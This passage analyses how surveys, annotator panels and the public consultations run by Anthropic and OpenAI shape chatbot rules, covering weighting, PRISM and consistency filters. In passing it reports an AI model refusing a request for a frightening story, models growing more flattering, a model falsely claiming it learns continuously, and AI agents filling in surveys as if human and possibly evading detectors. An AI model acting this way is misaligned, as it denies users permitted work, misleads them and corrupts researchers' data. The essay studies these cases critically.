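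Pollsters try to correct both kinds of panel by setting quotas, as citizens' assemblies do, and by weighting the responses afterwards. Suppose 35 per cent of adults have a degree, but 60 per cent of a panel's members do. The pollster counts each graduate as 35/60, or about 0.58, of a person and each non-graduate as 65/40, or about 1.63. If 70 per cent of the graduates and 40 per cent of the others choose the warm reply to the panicking presenter, its support is 58 per cent before weighting and 50.5 per cent after.

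Weighting makes the result less precise, because it relies more heavily on fewer people. Statisticians express this as an effective sample size, where w is each person's weight:

effective size = (Σw)² / Σw²

The weighted panel is roughly as precise as a random sample of 793 people. Like an assembly's quotas, weighting cannot correct for traits that nobody measured.

Pollsters normally pay panel members a flat fee for each survey because answering questions is a chore and unpaid surveys attract people with spare time or strong opinions.

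A survey panel is meant only to measure opinion. A poll showing that 70 per cent of people want a lower speed limit informs the government but does not change the limit. In Coyne's terms, the panel supplies evidence about a community's views. Its members need no mandate from the public, since each speaks only for herself. The quality of the evidence depends on whether the members are typical as a group and whether they give their real opinions.

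### What payment does to the answers

Money can change who answers a survey, as the blood-test experiment in Chicago showed. It is harder to find out whether money also changes what people say, because a survey that pays more attracts different people, whose answers might have differed anyway. A pollster could separate the two effects by offering everyone the same payment, waiting until they agreed, and then surprising a random half with a larger one. Both halves would contain the same kinds of people, so any difference in their answers would come from the money.

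A flat fee rewards people for rushing and gives them a reason to lie about who they are. Natalia Pinzón, who studies the integrity of online survey data, says in Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) that people have an incentive to take part even when they don't meet a survey's criteria. Such lying does the most harm in surveys of small groups. If 2 per cent of a panel belongs to a minority and 1 per cent of the rest pretend to, about a third of the people in the minority sample will be impostors.

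### Answers written by AI

Some survey answers may not come from people. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes an AI agent that filled in surveys as coherently and plausibly as a person. Westwood concluded that researchers can no longer assume a coherent answer came from a person. His experiment showed that such fraud is possible but did not measure how common it is.

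Prolific, which recruits people for paid online studies, funded an attempt to measure how many survey responses come from bots. According to Retraction Watch, its researchers flagged fewer than 1 per cent of about 4,800 responses from 12 survey companies as probably not human. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, where Anthropic found many of its annotators in 2022, they flagged about 16 per cent of 400 responses. The flagged responses were of poor quality, whereas the chatbots the team tested did better than people on nearly every measure. Andrew Gordon, the Prolific researcher who led the study, therefore thinks that most of the flagged responses came from old-fashioned scripts rather than chatbots.

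In the team's test, Prolific's detection tool made no mistakes on 125 surveys completed by AI and 124 completed by people, but this was a small sample. A tool that wrongly flagged 2 per cent of people would still have about one chance in twelve of a perfect score on 124 of them, so the "fewer than 1 per cent" flagged could all be false alarms. More seriously, the tool could miss agents designed to evade it, which would make the true figure higher. The study also used only participants with high approval ratings, and a less selective survey might include more AI responses.

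Westwood objected that Prolific has a financial stake in the result and has not let outsiders test its tool. In *Reply to Westwood* (Rothschild, Barari and colleagues, 2026), Gordon and four co-authors complained in turn that Westwood had withheld his code. They distinguish a person who asks a chatbot for help with an answer, an agent that completes a survey when someone gives it the link, and an agent that runs its own account on a panel. Westwood demonstrated the second. An agent running its own account would have to build a credible history and pass checks on its device and behaviour, and nobody in the dispute has shown that this happens on a large scale.

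Panel members who get help from a chatbot may be the bigger problem for research on how chatbots should behave. They are real people and count towards the panel's quotas, but the opinions they submit may be the chatbot's. A company that trained a model on their answers would then be copying another model's preferences. Meta may have done this when Appen's workers in Brazil asked ChatGPT for help.

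### PRISM

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues used an opt-in panel to find out what people want from chatbots. Late in 2023 they used Prolific to recruit 1,500 English speakers who were born in 75 countries and lived in 38. They paid participants £9 an hour, or about £10.50 each for a task that took 70 minutes on average.

The annotators first described themselves and wrote down how they thought an AI should behave. Most of them (1,396) then held conversations with chatbots, normally two about anything they liked, two about their values and two about something controversial. Up to four of 21 models replied to the opening message of each conversation, and the annotator rated every reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", then continued talking to the model they had rated highest. The researchers did not tell annotators what a good reply looked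 like or check their ratings against gold labels, so the annotators were much freer to use their own judgement than the contractors OpenAI hired in 2022.

About 300 of the annotators came from a sample matched to the UK census by age, ethnicity and gender, and another 300 from a similar US sample. The researchers partly corrected the imbalance that remained. They ran 33 separate studies in other countries so that places with many active Prolific workers would not dominate. The whole group was still disproportionately white, Western and educated.

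To see how much the choice of annotators matters, Kirk and colleagues simulated letting different groups choose the model. In each round they drew people at random from the US sample, found the model those people rated highest on average, and calculated how well it would suit everyone else. They drew either 10, 20, 50 or 100 people from the whole sample, or 100 people who were all men, all white or all aged 45 or over. They repeated the simulation for the UK.

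Small groups were more likely to pick a model that the population liked less. When only men chose, the population did worse than when 100 people from the full sample chose, and people left out of a group tended to be worse off. More surprisingly, when 100 white people chose, the US population did at least as well on average as when a representative group of 100 chose, but non-white people did worse.

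These findings are compatible because the average rating can rise while a minority is worse off. Suppose seven people in ten rate one model 2 points higher than another, and the other three rate it 3 points lower. The first model's average is half a point higher (0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 3), so a company looking only at averages would choose it. Representative sampling ensures that the data include the minority's ratings, but the company can still combine the ratings in a way that overrides the minority every time.

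No model was most people's first choice. Even the most popular one in the US sample was ranked first only 45 per cent of the time when it appeared alongside three others, compared with 25 per cent by chance. Rankings also varied by region. Mistral 7B, for example, rose seven places among annotators from Africa. But rankings from random samples of 100 people also varied a lot, so some of the regional differences are probably due to chance.

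PRISM did not oblige anyone to act on the feedback it collected. Its researchers describe this kind of participation as "thin" because people who provide feedback do not usually share in the profits. They add that effective participation requires people to be heard as well as asked.

### What researchers have done with PRISM

Other researchers have used PRISM widely because, unusually, it links each rating to a detailed profile of the person who gave it. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) uses it to build separate reward models for countries such as Chile and Israel. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) compares what people said they wanted from an AI with the replies they then favoured. In *PEBS* (2026), a reward model trained on data from some of the annotators was right 64 per cent of the time when predicting which of two replies other annotators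 would prefer, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, treated PRISM's annotators like volunteers for a citizens' assembly. They used LEXIMIN, the algorithm that selected Austria's Good Council, to draw a panel of 145 annotators who matched the US population on seven traits, including religion and education. They trained one model on the panel's preferences, another on those of all the annotators and a third on those of PRISM's own US sample. An AI judge compared the models' answers using principles that a separate group of about 1,000 Americans had drawn up. The panel's model won 62 per cent of comparisons with the model trained on all the annotators and 58 per cent with the one trained on the US sample.

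Only 56 of the 145 people on this "American" panel came from PRISM's US study. Most of the others were from Britain or other countries, because the algorithm drew from the whole dataset to meet its quotas. A married, employed Christian from Leeds can fill the same quotas as one from Ohio but may have quite different views on guns or free speech. The researchers accept that quotas are imperfect proxies for values. Given the panel's makeup, it is unclear why it did better than the sample of actual Americans. The researchers trained on only one panel, which may have been a lucky draw. They also gave each panel member equal influence, regardless of how many ratings that person had provided, and do not describe doing so for the US sample.

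Two years after PRISM, 530 of the original annotators returned for *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that tested models trained on their earlier ratings. Researchers worry that people who answer surveys repeatedly become unlike the public, because they learn how surveys work or start thinking about topics they would otherwise have ignored. The follow-up offers some evidence on this. The share of returning annotators who used AI models daily had risen from 5 to 32 per cent, as chatbots spread. Yet when they were shown what they had written in 2023 about how an AI should behave, 92 per cent said it still reflected their preferences. This is a lenient test, because they could see their old answers and people like to seem consistent. It also leaves out the nearly two-thirds of annotators who did not return.

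The returning annotators then talked to four models without knowing which was which. They chose the opening reply from a model tailored to their own past ratings as the best in 32 per cent of trials, the reply from a model trained on all the annotators' pooled ratings in 28 per cent, and the original model's reply in 22 per cent. A model given a written description of the person, sometimes only their demographics, came last at 18 per cent, but largely because its replies were shorter. On a 100-point scale, tailoring to the individual scored only about 1.5 points higher than pooled training.

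The two models trained on PRISM ratings also became more flattering and more likely to act like a friend, and annotators rewarded both traits. Even a perfectly representative panel might reward them. Its ratings would accurately measure what people enjoy in a short conversation, which may not be what they would choose after thinking about it.

### Does matching demographics capture views?

Demographic quotas assume that people's traits are related to their judgments. Li, Mire and colleagues (2026), in *PluriHarms*, tested this by asking 100 Americans to rate how harmful 150 chatbot requests were, from 0 to 100. Demographic and psychological traits together explained 2.3 per cent of the variation in ratings, or 6.9 per cent with combinations of traits included. The content of the requests explained 27 per cent. The researchers warn against dismissing the small share explained by traits, because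 much of the variation came from some requests being obviously worse than others, which raters' traits could not explain.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, avoided this problem by looking only at disagreement about the same text. Across three datasets on offensive language, no single demographic trait explained more than 6.2 per cent of that disagreement. Two people from the same group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than two people from different groups. In *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), a study of posts about US elections, the strongest link was between political ideology and whether people labelled a post as speculation, and it accounted for only about 7 per cent of the variation.

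Other studies compared demographics with individual differences. Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, analysed two datasets in full and found that no demographic trait had a clear effect on its own once they accounted for some annotators being stricter than others. The effect of some traits depended on the text. For example, hateful words influenced older annotators' ratings more than younger annotators' ratings. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, trained a model to predict individual ratings on five tasks, such as judging politeness. Including people's age, gender, race and education in the input barely improved predictions for people whose ratings were not in the training data. Identifying the individual annotator improved predictions a great deal when the training data included that person's ratings of other texts.

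It would be easy to conclude that a panel's make-up hardly matters, but that doesn't follow. Suppose a population has two groups of equal size, and 60 per cent of one group find a joke offensive compared with 40 per cent of the other. Pollsters would consider that a large gap. But someone who knew only a person's group would guess her answer correctly just 60 per cent of the time, and group membership would explain only 4 per cent of the variation. The same calculation for other gaps gives:

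| Share offended in each group | Correct guesses from knowing the group | Extra agreement within groups | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% and 45% | 55% | 1 point | 1% |
| 60% and 40% | 60% | 4 points | 4% |
| 70% and 30% | 70% | 16 points | 16% |

The published figures are therefore compatible with gaps of around 20 points on some questions. A gap of that size could decide the result, since a large panel drawn only from the first group would call the joke offensive by a clear majority, while one drawn only from the second would call it acceptable. Wang and colleagues explain that such differences appear only in groups because averaging many people's answers tends to cancel out personal quirks, but not differences that run through a whole group. In their experiments, giving a model people's demographics did little to improve its predictions about individuals but clearly improved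 its estimates of average opinion.

Demographic matching is worthwhile for a large panel, but a few people cannot reliably represent their group. If 60 per cent of a group are offended, a randomly chosen member has a 40 per cent chance of holding the minority view. The majority of nine randomly chosen members will match the group's majority only about 73 per cent of the time, compared with about 98 per cent for 101 members. In a representative sample of 300, like PRISM's, a group that makes up 3 per cent of the population has only nine members, too few to show reliably what the group thinks.

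### When people have no opinion to measure

All these methods assume that people have opinions to collect. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that annotators often have none. They draw on the political scientist Philip Converse, who reported in 1964 that people asked the same political question months apart often gave almost unrelated answers. He concluded that many of them had no opinion and answered anyway. Researchers call such an answer a non-attitude.

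Two other problems can look similar. In a constructed preference, someone forms an opinion on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. She may prefer a treatment described as having a 90 per cent survival rate to the same treatment described as having a 10 per cent death rate. A measurement artefact comes from the survey itself, for example when someone misreads the scale. Ghafouri and colleagues want companies to distinguish all three from genuine preferences by checking whether people answer the same question the same way twice.

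PRISM allows such a check because some annotators rated the same model reply more than once. The researchers found 44 cases in which the ratings differed by at least 15 points out of 100. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artefacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled view. One annotator rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another rated a noncommittal answer about whether the rapper Kanye West was a good role model at 87 and then 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

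These cases are weaker evidence than they look. The researchers selected cases that were inconsistent, so the sample does not show how common non-attitudes are. All 25 non-attitudes concerned factual questions or pleasantries such as greetings, and none concerned values. The researchers also classified each case partly by its subject, reasoning that nobody could have a real preference about a greeting. Annotators often saw several replies side by side, so the same "Hi there!" could get a lower rating next to a better greeting than next to a worse one. RLHF normally uses only how the replies compare with each other, which could stay the same even if their scores changed.

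The check on PluriHarms used pairs of similar requests. In three pairs that the researchers considered equivalent, 17 per cent of the annotators' paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One annotator rated a request for help in overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 and a reworded version at 0. That difference is hard to defend, but annotators as a whole also rated the first version about 15 points higher, perhaps because its wording suggested worse intentions. If so, the two requests were not quite equivalent.

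People's preferences can be inconsistent even within a single session. In PRISM-X, annotators both rated and ranked the same four conversations, and the model they rated highest was also the one they ranked first only 69 per cent of the time. No reward model could perfectly predict preferences that vary in this way.

### Who disappears when a company filters for consistency

A company might respond by removing its least consistent annotators. Ghafouri and colleagues tested what this would do to PluriHarms. They sorted the requests into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated for each annotator

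inconsistency = variance of her ratings within a theme / variance expected if her ratings were grouped at random.

The more consistent half of the annotators rated requests about 13 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half did. According to the paper's main text, filtering out the inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6 per cent of requests.

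Figures in the paper's appendix suggest a smaller effect. In simulated panels of five, the verdict changed on 17 of the 150 requests (11 per cent) when only consistent annotators took part, and on 11 when only inconsistent ones did. Together these make 28 changes, or about 19 per cent of 150, which is almost exactly the published percentage, so the main figure may combine both comparisons. The 13-point gap is also between the more and less consistent halves of the pool, so removing the less consistent half would raise the whole pool's average by only about half as much.

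Even an 11 per cent change would matter if the filter removed the wrong people, and the formula makes that possible. Suppose an annotator sees six requests about privacy and rates the three harmless ones 10 and the three dangerous ones 90. If her ratings on other themes are similarly divided, her inconsistency score will be about 1, which the researchers interpret as a sign of weak or absent preferences. Someone who rates almost every privacy request 70 will score much lower if her ratings differ between themes. The first annotator may be the more careful of the two, and might give the same ratings a week later. PluriHarms deliberately includes requests at every level of harm, so this could happen often.

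A company that used this filter would have stricter annotators, and a model trained on their judgments would probably refuse more requests. The panel's demographics wouldn't reveal the change. Ghafouri and colleagues found that traits such as age, race, education and politics barely predicted who was inconsistent, so the filtered panel could match the census as well as before. The filter tests whether annotators agree with themselves, rather than with the company as OpenAI's 2022 screen did. But it can still remove a point of view, even if the company can truthfully say it never looked at anyone's opinions. The researchers say it is still an open question whether filtering would produce better reward models.

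Removing people with no opinion can also misrepresent the public when it works as intended. If 40 per cent of people want a chatbot to discuss some topic, 30 per cent do not and 30 per cent have no view, a panel without the last group will show 57 per cent in favour, although only 40 per cent of the public are. Non-attitudes distort a measurement only if the pollster records them as opinions, so it would be more accurate to let people answer "no opinion" and publish how many did. There would be even less reason to exclude these people if the panel were supposed to decide the question. Jurors and assembly members are expected to arrive without a settled view, and undecided citizens have the same right to be represented as everyone else.

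Repeating a few questions is still a good idea, and Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that a basic version would add only 5 to 10 per cent to the cost of annotation. A company could use the repeats to discount answers that people contradict, while keeping those people in the dataset. It could also publish the results with and without the discounted answers, so outsiders could see whether discounting them had favoured one side.

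## The public consultations run by Anthropic and OpenAI

PRISM's researchers collected opinions that nobody had promised to use. By contrast, Anthropic in 2023 and OpenAI in 2025 each recruited about a thousand members of the public, asked them how a chatbot should behave, and then changed a model or a rulebook in response. Anthropic expected questions about the "democratic legitimacy" of AI to become more prominent, and OpenAI named greater legitimacy as a key goal of its work.

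Anthropic's partner was the Collective Intelligence Project, a San Francisco non-profit that works on public input into technology. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes what the partners did, and an earlier Anthropic blog post of the same name lists the judgement calls they made.

### Who took part in Anthropic's consultation

The survey company PureSpectrum supplied 1,002 US adults. Such companies rely mainly on opt-in panels. The researchers wanted the sample to match the US population by age, gender, income and region, but could not include race because PureSpectrum's tools did not track it. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) describes the sample as only "roughly representative".

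Huang and colleagues do not report what the participants earned. They mention pay only for the US workers who later compared the finished models, and who received at least California's minimum wage of $15.50 an hour. Without a figure for the participants, it is harder to judge who might have declined to take part. The omission matters less for judging the participants' independence, because the researchers knew them only by random ID numbers and did not check their votes against a right answer.

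The partners also admitted only people who said they had discussed generative AI with friends or family in the past month and had read news about it in the past four months. In pilots without this screen, many people had submitted spam or gone off topic. Huang and colleagues assumed that the screen would not bias the sample much, because 58 per cent of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023. But many people who have heard of ChatGPT have never discussed it with friends or family, so the screen probably excluded far more than the other 42 per cent.

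Nobody had to agree with Anthropic to pass. The screen could still have shifted the results if people who follow AI want different things from it. Let s be the share of adults who would pass, a the share of those people who favour some rule, and b the share of everyone else who favour it. True support is sa + (1 − s)b, but a survey of people who pass will find a, so its error is

a − [sa + (1 − s)b] = (1 − s)(a − b).

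If 30 per cent of adults would pass, and 70 per cent of them favour the rule compared with 55 per cent of the rest, the survey overstates support by 10.5 points.

### From 1,127 statements to 75 principles

Participants used Polis, an online tool where people vote on short statements and add their own. Each person had to vote on at least 30 statements before writing one, which cut down on duplicates and nonsense. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 votes per person.

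The researchers wrote 21 statements to start the process, because participants in the pilots were confused without examples. They thought these statements were unlikely to have affected the outcome much, since mainly the first few voters would have seen them. Yet at least nine of the 21 reappear almost word for word in the final constitution, including "The AI should be as helpful to the user as possible". Participants might well have proposed the same things themselves. They did not accept everything the researchers offered, since only one of the eight examples the researchers had marked as potentially controversial, the one about conspiracy theories, has a close counterpart in the final text.

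The Collective Intelligence Project alone moderated the statements, using criteria it had agreed with Anthropic in advance. It removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful remarks and requests that training could not satisfy, which left 275 statements. Some of these decisions were debatable. For example, the moderators removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because a chatbot could not report anything. A model that can send email can report illegal activity, so removing the statement today would exclude a serious policy question.

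To choose among the remaining statements, the researchers used a score called group-aware consensus. Polis had sorted participants by their voting patterns into two opinion groups, one nearly twice the size of the other. The score multiplies the share of each group that agreed with a statement:

score = P(agree | group A) × P(agree | group B).

A statement that 90 per cent of each group supports scores 0.81. A statement that 95 per cent of the first group and 50 per cent of the second support scores only 0.48, however large the first group is. The researchers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number they counted in Anthropic's own constitution, because they thought a text of similar length was more likely to work in training. This put the cutoff at 0.723, so a statement supported by 85 per cent of each group would have just missed it.

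*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the consultation as a step towards more democratic alignment, but raises the concern that it is also a kind of majority rule. The scoring partly addresses this concern, because the larger opinion group could not impose a rule that the smaller one disliked. It gives much less protection to minorities that do not form an opinion group of their own. If 95 per cent of each group supports a statement, and a minority making up 3 per cent of each group then turns against it, the score falls from 0.90 to 0.85 and the statement still passes easily.

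The high pass mark also removed most of what people disagreed about. The two opinion groups split over a statement that the AI should put the common good before individual rights, and over another that it should put individual liberty before collective welfare, so neither became a principle. Coyne would reserve public authority for political controversies, but Anthropic's procedure was least likely to produce answers on those. A rule about how to discuss abortion, for example, would seldom win 85 per cent support among two groups of Americans.

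Huang and colleagues were encouraged by how much participants agreed. The median statement divided them about as much as a seven-to-one vote would. But part of this agreement may come from how general the statements were. Nearly everybody wants a chatbot to be fair, but people who disagree about immigration will also disagree about which answer on immigration is fair. The researchers accept that agreement on a principle can hide disagreement about how to apply it, and suggest also asking people to judge particular cases.

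Finally, the researchers merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions beginning "Choose the response that…". Merging discarded some information about what mattered to people. If forty participants ask a chatbot not to lie and one asks it to be creative, a list with one line for each makes the two wishes look equally important. Anthropic was unsure whether merging was the right choice, and acknowledged that keeping duplicates would in some sense have preserved majority opinion better. The public constitution had 75 principles, compared with 58 in the company's, and the two shared roughly half their ideas. The public's version put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities.

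### The model trained on the public's principles

The researchers then used Constitutional AI, in which a model applies the written principles, to train two small models that differed only in their constitutions. Both models also learned from the same human feedback on helpfulness, so annotators hired by a company partly shaped even the "Public" model's behaviour.

The Public and Standard models performed almost identically on tests of general knowledge (72.3 and 72.4 per cent) and school mathematics (85.6 and 85.2 per cent). The Public model relied less on stereotypes in all nine categories of a bias test. Human raters found the two about equally helpful. The Standard model seems to have had a slight advantage on harmlessness. Its lead of 22 Elo points is equivalent to winning about 53 comparisons in 100, and Huang and colleagues call it only just statistically significant.

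On the opinion test that Santurkar and colleagues devised, the Public model, trained on the public's principles, resembled the public less than the model trained on the company's. Its answers were 2 to 3 points less like those of every political group, from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues think this is because it more often declined to give an opinion on politics. If so, the result fits what the participants asked for, which was an impartial chatbot and not one that shared their views. So a company cannot measure how well it has followed the public's wishes by checking whether its model's opinions match the public's.

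Two of the researchers also wrote prompts intended to bring out differences between the models. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the Public model explained why it was real, while the Standard model said it had no view on such claims. The Public model did worse in other examples. The public constitution has a principle in favour of the "least scary" response, and the Public model refused a user's request for a frightening story. Whoever proposed the principle may have been thinking of menacing chatbots rather than fiction. Another principle favours replies that show learning from mistakes. When asked if it could learn new things, the Public model falsely replied that it was designed to learn continuously, while the Standard model correctly said that it could not.

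These are selected examples, and the researchers had no direct measure of how closely either model followed its constitution. They also left the model to resolve conflicts between principles, as it had to do in the ghost story example. *C3AI* (2025), a later paper on writing and testing constitutions, also notes the lack of a direct measure of how closely models follow their constitutions.

### What became of the public constitution

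The instructions told participants that by voting they would "play a part in the decision-making processes at a leading AI lab". Anthropic had not committed to using the resulting constitution in Claude, its commercial model, and did not adopt it as a whole. However, according to Anthropic's model card for Claude 3, released in March 2024, the company added a principle, drawn from the consultation, that encourages respect for disability rights.

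Anthropic's staff wrote the constitution the company published in January 2026. Amanda Askell, who leads its work on Claude's character, was the main author, and Joe Carlsmith wrote substantial parts. The company sought comments from outside experts and earlier versions of Claude, but it does not credit a public consultation. By then, its own experiment had shown that a working model could be trained on principles written by ordinary people, so keeping the drafting in-house was not technically necessary.

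Anthropic has reasons for that choice. Its newer constitution explains at length why Claude should behave in certain ways, and a thousand people voting on single sentences could not easily produce that kind of explanation. But they could have voted on the constitution's conclusions, or on a few questions its authors found hard.

### OpenAI's survey

OpenAI asked people about an AI model's replies instead of rules. According to *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people took part. They lived in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States, and were originally from more than 50. Participants had to be able to read English but could explain their choices in their own language. OpenAI does not state in this account what it paid them.

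Participants judged replies to prompts and did not read the Model Spec itself. OpenAI selected prompts on which people might reasonably disagree and showed four replies to each. It generated three of them to cover a range of realistic opinions about the best answer and took the fourth from its model GPT-4o. Participants ranked the replies, gave their reasons, scored some grading criteria and wrote their own. Each person worked through 5 to 20 prompts.

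This method avoids some of the vagueness of Anthropic's principles, because a person who ranks four answers about immigration has to reveal what she considers fair. But she can only give her views on the subjects OpenAI chose. If she cares most about whether a chatbot should remember her conversations, and no prompt covers that, the survey will not record it.

### How much a thousand people can show

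Suppose OpenAI had drawn its participants at random. The usual 95 per cent margin of error for a percentage p from n people is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n),

which is largest when opinion is evenly divided. About 333 of the participants lived in the United States. The other 667 or so were spread over 18 countries, an average of 37 each.

| Group | People | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| All participants | 1,000 | 3 points |
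| United States | 333 | 5 points |
| An average other country | 37 | 16 points |
| The difference between two such countries | 37 each | 23 points |

If half the participants in one country and 70 per cent in another preferred the same reply, the gap could easily be due to chance. To estimate preferences in each of the 19 countries to within 5 percentage points, OpenAI would have needed about 385 people per country, or roughly 7,300 altogether.

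Estimates of opinion on a single prompt are even less certain, because each person saw at most 20 prompts. If 1,000 people each judged ten prompts from a set of 500, the average prompt would have 20 judges. About seven would be American, and each other country would supply fewer than one on average.

Pooling all the participants gives a smaller margin of error, but it is unclear whose opinion the pooled figure measures. Americans made up a third of the participants but are about 4 per cent of the world's population. Suppose 70 per cent of Americans and 40 per cent of everyone else want a chatbot to answer some question. The pooled result would be an even split, although worldwide support would be about 41 per cent.

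All these margins assume random selection, which OpenAI did not use. Its language rule also creates a separate error, which can be calculated with the formula used for Anthropic's screen. In a country where one adult in five reads English, and where support for a rule is 20 points higher among those who do, the survey would overstate support by 16 points. That error is as large as the margin of error for 37 people, and surveying 37,000 people would not reduce it. OpenAI acknowledges that the language rule introduced selection bias and that its sample was small compared with the world's population, and it describes the exercise as an early experiment.

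### What 80 per cent agreement means

To compare participants' preferences with the rules in its Model Spec, OpenAI gave the document to GPT-5 Thinking, a reasoning model, and had it rank the same four replies. Participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80 per cent of the time. OpenAI concluded that people largely agreed with the Spec.

Whether 80 per cent agreement is high depends on the replies. Four replies form six pairs, and two people who rank them at random will agree on half the pairs on average. If OpenAI counted pairs, 80 per cent is three-fifths of the way from chance to perfect agreement. But if one reply is so bad that everybody ranks it last, three of the six pairs are settled. Overall agreement would then be 75 per cent even if people agreed with the ranker on the other three pairs only half the time. A score of 80 per cent would mean 60 per cent agreement on those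 three harder pairs.

OpenAI tried to produce replies that reflected real differences of opinion, so its figure may not be inflated in this way. An outsider could check this by removing each prompt's least popular reply from the published data and recalculating the figure.

OpenAI points out that the model that ranked the replies had already learned from data about human preferences, and that the Spec is vague enough for different models to interpret it differently. The model's rankings might therefore have matched people's even without the Spec. OpenAI could test this by having the same model rank the replies with no Spec, or with one containing different rules. If agreement stayed near 80 per cent, the figure would be weak evidence that people supported the rules.

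### What OpenAI adopted and what it refused

Agreement was high on honesty, humility, fairness and objectivity. Disagreement was mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI used two methods to draft changes to the Spec that addressed these disagreements. In one, a reasoning model looked for patterns of disagreement, suggested changes and kept those that brought the ranker closer to the participants. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model checked whether participants' written reasons supported them. The researcher noticed some things that the automated method missed, for example that people would want a chatbot to notice indirect signs that a user was suicidal.

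OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally. Some clarified a rule that participants already supported, while others changed a principle. The company adopted some, deferred others and rejected the rest on grounds of principle or feasibility. Notable changes it did not adopt concerned political content tailored to a particular audience and erotica for adults.

Its reasons are serious. Someone ranking a single persuasive message for a single voter has no reason to think about a campaign that sends a million of them. Participants also judged erotica without weighing children's safety or the risk that users would become emotionally dependent on a chatbot. A company that knew about these dangers and ignored them because of a survey would be acting irresponsibly.

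However, OpenAI chose a method that gave people no chance to consider those dangers. Members of a citizens' assembly would have heard from experts on elections and child protection before voting, and some might have changed their minds. OpenAI recognises the problem and says larger changes need more deliberation. Until it organises that deliberation, it can discount the public's view on almost any risky subject by saying people had not been told enough.

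The company also said it would be less likely to adopt a change the higher the rule stood in the Spec's hierarchy. Participants therefore had the most influence over the lowest rules, which are defaults that users can already switch off, and the least over the highest, which neither users nor developers can override.

OpenAI did not show participants the final proposals or ask whether it had understood them. It lists this as a limitation, and could have checked cheaply by asking the same thousand people a follow-up question. Jurors announce their own verdict, and assembly members usually vote on their own recommendations, so neither group relies on an organiser to infer what it meant. OpenAI also says that a process with many automated parts may not offer enough legitimacy, because people find such parts hard to interpret.

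It is unclear how many of the adopted changes are still in force. In October 2026, OpenAI announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it had reorganised the document around five values, such as minimising harm and being honest. The revision also removed much of the detailed guidance on style. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new versions and found them similar in philosophy and practice. The participants' main disagreements had concerned political and sexual content, not style, so the changes made in response have probably survived in some form. OpenAI could remove the doubt by marking the passages that came from public input and explaining any later change to them.

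OpenAI chose what to keep from its public consultation. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the company says it writes the Spec and sets the boundaries within which developers and users direct the model.

### Who controlled each step

The two companies gave the public control over different parts of the process:

| | Anthropic, 2023 | OpenAI, 2025 |
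|---|---|---|
| **Who could take part** | US adults who had read about and discussed generative AI | People in 19 countries who could read English |
| **Who set the question** | The organisers asked for rules and wrote 21 examples, and participants wrote the rest | OpenAI chose the prompts and replies, and participants could add grading criteria |
| **Who interpreted the answers** | The Collective Intelligence Project moderated, and researchers from both organisations merged and reworded | An OpenAI researcher and reasoning models |
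| **Who could refuse the result** | Anthropic, which decided what to use in Claude | OpenAI's internal reviewers |
| **What changed** | A research model, and one principle for Claude | Some of the wording of the Model Spec |

Anthropic's participants had more say over the agenda, and an outside organisation did part of the interpretation. OpenAI's participants could influence a commercial product more directly, because the company intended from the start to revise the rules for models that people were using. In both cases, participants could give any answer they liked without risking their next contract, which is more freedom than most annotators have. The companies still chose the questions and decided what to do with the answers.

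Neither consultation met Coyne's conditions for authority, because the samples were not random or fully representative and neither company agreed in advance to be bound by the results. In his terms, the participants provided evidence about a community's views, and a company that presented such evidence as a public mandate would be guilty of misattribution. Huang and colleagues avoid this by saying they do not want to claim that their participants expressed the will of the US public as a whole. OpenAI has been less careful. *Our approach to the Model Spec* says the company is investing in mechanisms like collective alignment "to help keep humanity in control" of how people use AI and how it behaves. But OpenAI can reject the results of its surveys, so they do not give humanity that control.

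### Critics and defenders

Sarin and Bao have raised the worry of capture, in which a process meant to restrain a company ends up serving it. This can happen without dishonesty. A firm that picks the prompts, employs the interpreters and reviews the proposals can expect few results that would cost it much money. Neither consultation asked whether the company should delay a model, charge less for it or refuse a military contract. Huang and colleagues recognise the danger of capture and warn that their method could distract from the need for public input into how AI companies are run.

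Both companies published data that critics can use to check some of their work. Anthropic released the votes, the code and examples of the statements it had left out. One of these, which had little support, opposed training AI on principles of diversity, equity and inclusion. OpenAI released its participants' responses. Anyone who suspects that the researchers merged statements unfairly, or that a rejected proposal was more popular than it looked, can go through the data. Publishing the data makes it harder to misreport the answers, but it doesn't make up for questions the companies never asked.

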